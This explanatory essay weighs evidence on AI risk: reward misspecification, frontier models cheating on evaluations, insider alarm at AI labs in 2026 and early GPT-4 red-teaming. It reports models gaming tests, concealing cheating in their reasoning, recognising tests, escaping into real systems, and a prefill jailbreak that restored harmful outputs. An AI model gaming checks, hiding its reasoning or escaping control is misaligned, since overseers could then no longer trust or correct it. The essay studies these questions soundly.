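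More skill made this worse because of how the game awarded points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving the course earns two points a second, while circling in the lagoon earns three with perfect timing but only one if the agent keeps mistiming its turns. A clumsy agent scores more by racing, but with enough practice at hitting targets it would score more by circling. DeepMind (2020) described this as the reward for hitting targets changing the optimal policy, meaning the behaviour that earns the most reward. A better learning method would therefore have found the lagoon sooner.

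OpenAI described only one agent, so the case does not show how behaviour changes with ability. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this by training agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, then scoring them on what the designers really wanted. In one setting, the agent controlled cars joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small models learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. This let the many cars already on the motorway keep going without slowing down, which raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck.

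In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents did worse by the true measure, and in four of those five the change was sudden. In the other four cases, the flawed reward did not have this effect. In an aeroplane game, for example, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger models generally earned more of the game's ordinary points too, because they flew better. A wrong measure becomes dangerous when the best way to score well differs from the best way to do the job, and a designer may not know in advance whether the two differ.

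### A model that gamed its exam

Frontier models now do something similar in tests of their ability. The evaluation group METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment to find out about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate of its ability then depended mostly on what the testers did with those attempts:

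| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Like the boat's score, the pass mark no longer measured what the testers cared about. METR noted that the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the result does not show how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

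### What happens as models improve

Better models have fewer failures of ability, but for failures of aim the evidence is mixed.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature but not the tests that used the features together. It measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero, and the worst gaps grew with the size of the program.

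This measure may mix the two kinds of failure, because an agent could build every feature honestly and still lack the skill to make them work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. A weak model that fails everything would also appear perfectly honest on this measure. Some of the programs in *SpecBench* were less ambiguous, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

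Other results are less encouraging. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. In one of the eight test settings, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase was due to greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to cheat. Telling models not to exploit particular loopholes, or letting them give up, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

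The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not consistently try more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of these models. AISI thinks that training methods have a large effect on the rate. Rogero (2026) reviewed this research in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The review also called the results on frequency mixed, but found that cheating methods were becoming more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on a test.

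The defensible claim is therefore that greater ability alone does not remove failures of aim, not that they must become more frequent. Harm could also rise while the rate stays the same, as AISI notes, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

Hägele and colleagues offer a way to think about the long run. They divide a model's consistent error, its bias, into two parts:

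bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from what people intended

In the boat's case, clumsy steering that lost points would belong to the first part, and the choice of points as the reward belongs to the second. The researchers worry that where developers have specified the objective badly, the second part would dominate as models become more capable and their other errors approach zero. They did not observe this. They believed that the objectives in their own tests were sound, and in those tests larger models became more consistent on easy questions, while their errors on the hardest ones stayed erratic or became more so.

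### What an engineer can tell from the bench

A failure of aim often looks like a success, which makes it hard for practitioners to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Engineers usually check the logs after a crash but not after a passing test. According to Rogero, the coding-tool company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by one Claude model at a standard set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Engineers who learn about AI mainly by fixing what breaks will miss most cases like these.

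The two kinds of failure also occur together. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult problems from large software projects, with future fixes removed and no internet access. Nearly every model still went looking for the answer. The models typically tried to solve the problem first and searched the project's history when they got stuck, and the searching was concentrated on the hardest problems. Being unable to solve a problem led them to pursue the wrong aim. If this pattern is general, an engineer who assigns easy work will see little cheating, and cheating on any fixed set of tasks could fall as models improve, then reappear on harder tasks.

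Asking the model what it did is not much help. When AISI questioned models about cheating attempts, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

A controlled comparison works better. Cursor ran models under its usual test conditions and under stricter ones to separate coding ability from access to known fixes. On one benchmark, the score for Claude Opus 4.8 at its top setting fell from 91% to 82%. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap of any on another benchmark. Such comparisons take time and planning, so engineers rarely make them while fixing a product.

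### Are these only bugs?

A sceptic can reply that all of these are ordinary bugs. Somebody specified the task badly, the software did what the specification rewarded, and testing exposed the mistake. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that badly instructed AI "is not a new problem." Anyone who watched the boat could see what was wrong, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. Gui calls the search for answers a shortcut learned from leaky training environments, "not a sign of intelligence". Developers can repair those environments.

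The reply explains well where the behaviour comes from. It is also right to limit what the examples prove, since none required a lasting goal or hostility to people. The boat's agent pursued points in one game. A system that searches for a test's answers would need much broader aims and much more power to threaten humanity.

The confidence in testing is the weaker part. OpenAI's own benchmark used the score that the boat was exploiting, and somebody noticed only by watching the boat. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found in their simulations mean that tests of one model may give little warning about a slightly larger one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes the same danger during training, where the measured and true rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the measured one keeps climbing. Developers can also get used to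 a fault that has done no harm so far, as NASA did with the Space Shuttle.

Testing becomes harder still if the system knows it is being tested. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that careful scrutiny might uncover much misbehaviour, but that this will be significantly harder once models understand their own situation. METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, but still found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release.

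## The case for alarm after close use of the strongest models

Employees of AI companies have much of the access that outside testers lack, and in 2026 many of them said publicly that they were worried. They argue that long use of a strong model shows how many kinds of tasks it can do, how long it will keep working at a problem, and how often it succeeds at tasks its test scores did not suggest it could do. They see this before the public does because their companies use new models internally first. They also say that methods for controlling the models are improving more slowly than the models.

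### What the staff describe

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a public statement about the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the early signatures and the 70 comments submitted with them. Alex Cloud, who works at Anthropic, wrote that a year earlier Claude only answered questions and suggested additions to code that Cloud wrote. Cloud reported now writing no code and giving Claude general instructions for experiments, which Claude runs faster than Cloud ever could. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic (the stage that produces Claude's base models), wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments.

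Cloud was describing how a whole job had changed over a year, which test scores can easily miss because tests usually set separate tasks. The company's records partly support Cloud's account. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, and Anthropic's staff had already overrated some of Mythos Preview's research contributions in its first weeks.

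Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google with ten years in AI, commented that the speed of progress surprised her again every few months, even though she kept updating her predictions. A forecaster who repeatedly underestimates progress should probably predict faster progress, so Chan's experience is a reason to expect fast progress. A list of her predictions would make the evidence stronger, since people remember startling successes more easily than uneventful months.

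Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee who felt on good days that "nothing I do matters", because the automation was better and faster. On other days everything broke, and the employee didn't understand why. Someone listening to this employee would get a very different idea of the technology depending on which days they heard about.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that developers can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but have no method that makes good behaviour dependable. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google said in his comment on the July statement that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that summer, within about a week of one another, that models under test had escaped and entered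 real computer systems without permission.

These events show that control is incomplete. Showing that it is falling further behind ability would require measuring both over time, and the research on cheating has not found a steady rise in its frequency. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at both companies have said more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, but accept that the consequences can be more severe when they don't.

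### Three changes of mind in 2023

Three eminent researchers had publicly expressed alarm three years earlier, around the time people with early access to GPT-4 were reporting their own surprise. Using or watching AI systems changed each researcher's view of what the systems could do, but most of their reasons for expecting danger came from argument.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely. Fortune (2023) reported that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* traces the switch partly to PaLM, a Google language model that explained to him why a joke was funny. Hinton had just made the joke up, so the model could not have memorised an explanation. He had been telling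 people for years that AI would not be able to explain jokes for a long time.

The researchers on Yudkowsky's panel could hardly name a feat they were sure was out of reach for machines. Hinton had named one in advance and then watched a machine do it, which makes the episode more informative than ordinary amazement. But it involved only one joke, which he later couldn't remember, so nobody can repeat the test. He had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years to surpass people, but now thought 5 to 20 more likely.

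That was a forecast about ability, while Hinton's reasons for expecting trouble were more theoretical. PaLM could reason despite being far simpler than a brain, so he gave up the idea that software would have to be about as complex as a brain to do so. Neural networks can also share what they have learned much more efficiently than people, who have to put it into sentences. He argued that having more control over its surroundings helps a system achieve almost any goal, so it might seek control even when the goal is harmless. PaLM's explanation of the joke was not evidence for this last claim, which is the one that explains why ability would be dangerous.

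TIME reported that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT after its release in November 2022. He spent the winter and much of the spring adjusting to how soon AI might surpass people. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) explained that he had mostly not thought about harmful uses of his research before then, because its results seemed so far from human capabilities. He had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. ChatGPT made human-level ability seem much closer, which removed his main reason for not worrying, but that is not yet a reason to expect catastrophe.

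Bengio (2023) set out those reasons separately in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He argued that superhuman AI could arrive within a few years, though it might take decades, that digital machines have advantages over biological ones, and that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention when the harm would be so large. A reader could judge these arguments without having used ChatGPT. Bengio said he wrote them out partly because he would really like someone to convince him that there was no need to worry.

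LeCun had access to the same chatbots and concluded that they lacked a world model. In his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio asked how generally rational colleagues with shared values could disagree so strongly, and called for more humility. Their disagreement shows at least that experts on neural networks can use a strong chatbot and still differ about the risk.

The third was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. His case is awkward for anyone who trusts the lessons of debugging, because he had learned them himself. He told Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that he took up programming around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. Even a program that ran might not do what he wanted, because he had written the instructions incorrectly. He came to think of computers as extremely rigid, and thought it would be hundreds of years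 before one came anywhere near a human mind.

Hofstadter had learned something true from experience about the computers of the 1960s, but wrongly extended it to all later ones. Later programs beat the best players at chess and Go, and got better at translation and at answering hard questions in ordinary language. He had thought computers shouldn't be able to do such things. He changed his mind mainly by following these public advances, and had been voicing his fears in private since at least 2014, long before ChatGPT.

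Hofstadter also knew about the failures. He told Kim about a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1, since that gives 4. He paid more attention to such nonsense becoming rarer than to the error itself, though an engineer might have taken the error as a sign that a mechanism was missing.

Some of his argument is philosophical. He reasoned that if a system's words match the world consistently over a long time, they have meaning, so there are ideas and thinking behind them, and then some degree of consciousness. He called this "a kind of a slippery slope". This is the weakest part of his case, since people readily see minds in chatbots that may not have them. But his fear also rested on the machines' speed and knowledge, which don't depend on consciousness. He said AI might conceivably destroy humanity, but that this was unclear, and he was just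 as distressed by the thought of people becoming as insignificant beside it as cockroaches are beside us. He could not say when this would happen, though part of him thought five years and part of him twenty.

### Resignations, a letter and an estimate

The first researchers to leave publicly in 2026 said rather little about AI itself. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that in February one researcher left Anthropic, partly to write poetry, and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns. The Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to Gizmodo. Hieu Pham, another OpenAI employee, wrote: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "feel" suggests that he already knew the argument and that something had made it vivid. Axios also reported that most people at these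 companies remained confident they could steer the technology without great damage to society.

The July statement had much broader support. Its signatories, who numbered 1,324 according to Willison, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned of a real risk that AI would soon speed up AI research until progress outran people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of pacing that research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that an adviser who had talked to many of the signatories said they didn't want a pause.

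The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the statement as unmistakable proof that many employees expected this acceleration soon and were "terrified" of it. Some of the comments support that word. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "quite scared of the pace of progress", and his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". But Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and an anonymous signatory at Meta thought people had exaggerated the models' advanced hacking abilities. Zvi thinks the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views of the danger could all sign. The statement is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option of slowing down, but not of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

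Most employees did not sign. Zvi quotes a first-day count in which 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, based on staff totals from LinkedIn. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, or not seen the page. Signing also does not prove that someone does close technical work, since the list includes a recruiter and an account executive.

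Jacob Coxon had signed too. On 8 September, after three years in pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that his argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the competitive pressure on them.

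Coxon's alarm was based partly on what he had seen. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing they were being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", and published evaluations support this. He also expected that racing companies would end up cutting corners, though he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. His posts reached over 100 million people, but Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

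Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprints his reply. Ng's hypothetical calculation for the Senate gave one in ten million over a century. Hubinger's figure is over a million times higher and covers a tenth of the time, although Ng's calculation covered only one scenario.

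Both men know AI systems well, so experience alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. They probably disagree more about what very capable systems would aim at and whether anybody would stop them in time. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence pursue the aims people intend, and was not clearly on track to get one. He is well placed to know this, but the percentage is his own judgment, and he did not show how he reached it.

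Marks wrote of his colleagues, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, the people with the widest view of the technology are the most concerned about it. But he was writing in a personal capacity and offered no figures. Seniority and concern could also go together because a company founded by people worried about AI will tend to attract and promote others who share the worry.

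The July statement does little to settle this. Zvi observed that well-known senior people signed at a much higher rate than staff in general, but that the effort to collect signatures seemed to have focused on them. Some employees have the opposite impression of their bosses, and several told Mills in November that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts might be true if Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant managers. Coxon offered another explanation, that many executives and senior researchers use sensible-sounding words with the press but express fear in private.

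Mills's 24 November report for Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Recent advances had shocked researchers, and in internal tests the models had become difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

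### Is it advertising?

Many critics suspect that this alarm is good for business, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The Next Web noted in June that within about two weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published warnings that AI was outrunning regulation and filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also released Fable 5, its most capable public model so far. The Next Web added that issuing a warning requires no sacrifice, while launches and filings show what a company is committed to. A related suspicion is that the companies want regulation because it would protect firms that are already large.

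The suspicion fits companies better than individuals. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he still stood to gain from enthusiasm about AI, but he accused OpenAI as well. Hofstadter, a professor with no AI product to sell, told Kim that thinking about AI had left him more depressed than he had been in a very long time.

Alarm may be a poor sales pitch even for the AI companies. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, which suggests they didn't think such talk raised the share price. OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on the Astra model. Delays set back a company in a race, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a blog post. A company that sells shares is also legally required to tell investors about its risks,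 even if doing so is bad marketing.

Commercial motives could still influence the timing and strength of a company's warnings. But they don't determine whether a warning is true, since a company can profit from an accurate warning and sincere people can be wrong.

### What outsiders can check

Axios's editors called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". They published the warnings because the people giving them had seen models that the public had not. That access is a good reason to listen, but because readers lack it, they can't tell an accurate account from an exaggerated one. Readers of the November report also don't know who the sources were, how many worked directly with the models, or whether calmer colleagues declined to talk.

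Still, the insiders' claims are not all equally hard to check.

| Claim | What the public record contains | What still depends on trust or impression |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far stronger than public ones | An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results | How large the difference is outside mathematics |
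| Models act against their developers' wishes | The companies' own disclosures, and 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in cybersecurity tests | How often this happens in ordinary work |
| The best internal models hide their reasoning or give cover stories | AISI's finding that weaker, public models often left cheating out of their written reasoning | Whether the internal models do it more, and whether they mean to deceive |
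| Many staff think the newest models are unsafe to release | The July signatures, which concern a different question | How many staff hold this view |
| AI could kill everyone within a decade | Nothing direct, since this is a forecast | The probability, and most of the premises behind it |

The mathematics is unusually good evidence because other people can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. It also supports the claim that staff see abilities before the public does. But it is evidence only of ability. The claims that matter most for catastrophe are lower in the table, and outsiders have much less evidence for judging them.

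### Being impressed by ability

A harmless model and a dangerous one could both have explained Hinton's joke. The same is true of the proofs, Cloud's experiments and most of what impresses people who use these systems. Sceptics can therefore accept everything the staff say about the models' abilities and still ask whether any of it is evidence of bad aims.

The usual reply is that ability matters because models' weakness has limited the harm they could do. Once a model can do complex technical work, safety depends more on its aims and on the people watching it, as Anthropic accepts. This is a good reason to pay more attention to aims as models improve, but it isn't evidence of what those aims are.

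The alarmed staff can point to the summer's incidents. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, disputes what those incidents show. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that prompts a language model for its next step, carries out the answer and repeats. He argues that the agents in the incidents belonged to a narrow and reckless type. Their developers had given them hacking tools, removed the usual safeguards and let them run for long periods without supervision. He contrasts them with everyday coding agents, noting that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of their activity and found no high-severity incidents. He thinks the companies could stop building the dangerous type and lose almost no revenue.

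Newport's contrast usefully corrects anyone who takes the incidents as typical of AI, but it is less reassuring about the future. The July signatories were worried about AI that does AI research, and that work would be hard to automate without agents that run for a long time with powerful tools and little supervision. Newport says the companies are rushing to give such agents more power and independence. He doesn't think language-model agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects them to do serious harm anyway and wants action to stop it. He is closer to Marks on that narrower point than the tone of his essay suggests.

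One researcher told Mills that if developers make models that are actually smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a prediction about future systems, and nobody has observed it in the form the researcher fears. If it is right, hands-on experience would be less valuable as evidence, because months of pleasant and productive work with such a model would be compatible with both good aims and well-hidden bad ones. Users would then need a test of whether a model will keep behaving well when it matters, and Dotiwalla says that test is missing.

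## What early users of GPT-4 saw, and how their judgments fared

Outsiders cannot yet check most of what AI company staff say about the unreleased models of 2026, but they can check what early users said about GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, a small group used it while everyone else judged AI from older, much weaker models, including GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. Some of the early users wrote down at the time what they thought GPT-4 could do and how dangerous it was.

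### Who had access, and on what terms

OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 first. In late August 2022, the company opened a preview to selected customers, including Waymark, a small firm whose software makes video adverts. Nathan Labenz, who led Waymark's AI research, had often sent OpenAI useful feedback.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for a red team the same month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 took part, from fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They used early versions of GPT-4 with few safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team* that they spent 10 to 40 hours each over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

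Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI and a large investor in it, got a secret demonstration of GPT-4 in September. According to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a limited number of Microsoft researchers then signed non-disclosure agreements and spent weeks trying the model out. They could not discuss it with anyone who lacked access, so a small group of them met every Friday to compare notes.

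These months make only a rough natural experiment, because access was not random. Labenz got access because he was a keen customer, and the Microsoft researchers worked for a company with money at stake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked red-teamers for their previous work on particular risks, and that its recruiting probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Some of the reactions therefore reflect who had access, so the most useful evidence comes from the people who changed their minds.

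### Labenz's two months

Labenz got the email at midnight and stayed up. By 1.11 a.m. he was thinking about universal basic income, and within hours he had written a message in which he called the model "a paradigm shifting technology". He quotes the message in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the account he published in November 2023.

Nathan Labenz started by giving GPT-4 tasks that earlier models had failed. He described them two weeks after the public release in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. When he asked for seven-word opening sentences for children's stories, every sentence had exactly seven words. GPT-4 also wrote a usable Waymark video script without being given any examples, which no previous model had managed.

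Expert advice was harder to test because, as Labenz knew, language models make things up and a layman can't easily tell. So he replayed consultations he had already had. He told the model it was a doctor, an immigration lawyer or a mechanic, played himself, and compared its advice with what the real professional had told him.

The dental case impressed Labenz most. Years before, a dentist had stuck a lump of material behind one of his teeth, believing that pressure from his tongue would straighten the tooth. According to the model's answer, none of the possible explanations sounded like standard practice. The answer mentioned that dentists harden one such material with ultraviolet light, and Labenz then remembered the light. It recommended the procedure that a second dentist had used to remove the lump, except that it predicted a numbing injection, which he had not had.

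This was a better test than a casual chat because he knew how the real case had ended, and the case was too unusual to have many close matches online. But he was the only judge, and the model prompted his memory of the ultraviolet light, so his memory wasn't an independent check on that detail.

He called GPT-4 "human-level" but not human-like. It matched experts on many routine tasks but produced no new insights. He made a stronger claim to OpenAI, writing that for more than 80% of people the company had created "Superintelligence", able to do nearly every cognitive task those people could.

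One of his own experiments is evidence against that stronger claim. He set GPT-4 up to run code, search the web and hand parts of a job to copies of itself, then asked it whether Queen Elizabeth, who had just died, was alive. The model divided up the work sensibly and found the right web pages, but then wrote code that looked for the exact words "Queen Elizabeth dies" in a headline. When the code did not find them, the model concluded that she was still on the throne. A final checking step, also run by the model, approved the answer. Labenz never overcame this problem, though almost anyone who could read the page would have answered correctly.

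Labenz took a bleaker view of the model's obedience. The first version he used had no training to refuse requests, because OpenAI had trained it only to satisfy the user. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it eventually suggested assassinating people in the field and named some, with reasons. OpenAI later gave him a "safety" version that it expected to refuse such requests. This version refused a blunt question about mass killing, but Labenz got the old behaviour back within minutes by writing the first few words of the model's reply himself. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce it.

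He nevertheless supported releasing GPT-4. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that he thought the model might help somebody do something terrible but was too weak to cause a catastrophe. He feared the next model, because the models' abilities seemed to be growing much faster than control over them.

### Testers who noticed less

Labenz says he worked 80 hours a week on this, unpaid, for two months. The rest of the red team disappointed him. He counted about 30 participants, thought only half were engaged, and found that most had little skill in writing prompts. (OpenAI's figure of more than 50 covers the whole period up to the release, and he saw only the first part.) But many of the testers who talked to Murgia called OpenAI's safety assessment rigorous.

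One tester reported "No improvement over GPT-3." Labenz was sure this was wrong. At the time, users often had to prompt the model to work through a problem in steps, and he thought his colleagues' wording kept it from doing so. He would post an improved prompt and get a much better answer.

Early users could also have missed the improvement by trying only a few ordinary requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later showed that people who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of about 5,000 prompts from real users. On the rest, they did not prefer GPT-4's answer, so someone who tried only a handful of prompts might honestly have reported nothing new.

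### Why OpenAI's staff seemed unimpressed

In a customer interview, an OpenAI employee asked Labenz whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. Labenz burst out that he already preferred it to going to a doctor. The employee was noncommittal. OpenAI had previously built models it thought were a big deal, but the public had not taken to them.

Labenz offered OpenAI an explanation for this coolness. He wrote that the model often turned out to be "a total bullshitter" for the 0.1% of people who push at the boundaries of human knowledge. Perhaps, he suggested, everyone at OpenAI belonged to that 0.1% and so concentrated on failures at the frontier. The engineers who thought catastrophe absurd also spent their days on what AI still got wrong, though mostly on more ordinary errors.

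A year later he preferred a different explanation, that most of the OpenAI team were not yet using AI intensively. Earlier models had been too weak to help with their daily work, so they weren't in the habit of using AI. On this account they had hardly used the model they built, whereas his first explanation assumed they had used it plenty but seen an unrepresentative sample of what it did.

Both are guesses from a few conversations. A more mundane possibility is that the staff were impressed but could not say so. Labenz describes something close to a no-comment policy, though when he asked the staff whether anyone had coached them to play the model down, they said no.

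Their doubts about the public were badly wrong. Labenz believes that ChatGPT's early user numbers were higher than any guess in OpenAI's internal pool. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5, and the staff already knew they had a better model. They had evidently learned little from building a model about what millions of people would want to do with it.

### The director who had not tried it

Labenz asked OpenAI whether it had set conditions for the release and what it would do if it could not control a later model. The staff would not tell him. He consulted friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. They had heard rumours of GPT-4 but no credible account of what it could do.

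By then Labenz had been using the model for about two months. The director he spoke to had seen a demonstration and heard that it was good, but had not used it. As Labenz remembers it, the director was "confident" of getting access if they wanted it. Labenz was astonished, and mainly advised the director to try it.

OpenAI removed him from the programme after another red-teamer told the company what he was doing. The director then wrote that the staff said he was guilty of "indiscretions", and that the matter would continue internally.

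Labenz says he has recalled the conversation so often that his memory of it may have shifted. His account also concerns only one director, so it doesn't show what the rest of the board knew. He told the story after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", and he suggested that episodes like his might have contributed to the dismissal. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours cautioned that almost everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific disagreement over safety.

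The story is still relevant to oversight because a director who relies on a demonstration sees only what the staff choose to show, and the staff may not have known how to interpret the model's behavior either.

### Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence

In March 2023, 14 Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper on what they had seen. Their definition of AGI, quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), requires broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level.

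Its lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, explained the method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). His team distrusted the standard benchmarks because most were too easy for GPT-4 and because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, which might have included the answers. Bubeck gave the example of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests with a hidden code meant to show whether a model has trained on it. GPT-4 could reproduce the code. (OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake, and left it out of the results.) The researchers therefore made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online, and asked follow-up questions about the answers, as in an interview.

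Early users of GPT-4 asked, for example, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The older ChatGPT balanced the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, rested the laptop on them, and finished with the bottle and the nail.

Bubeck also asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in technical papers. As far as the researchers understood, the model had trained only on text, but it wrote code that drew a crude unicorn out of ovals and rectangles. His colleague Ece Kamar assumed that it had memorised one from somewhere. To check, the researchers deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, gave the altered code to a new session and asked it to add a horn. The model put the horn on the head. This is better evidence of the model's ability than the original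 drawing, because a model that had only copied a memorised drawing would not have been able to place the horn on the altered one.

A third test asked where two men would look for a cat after one of them had moved it while the other was out. GPT-4 answered correctly for both men and for the cat, and added that the box and the basket thought nothing because they were not sentient. The answer delighted and disturbed Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, but it is weaker evidence. Psychologists have used versions of this puzzle for decades, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, which is the reason the researchers gave for avoiding benchmarks.

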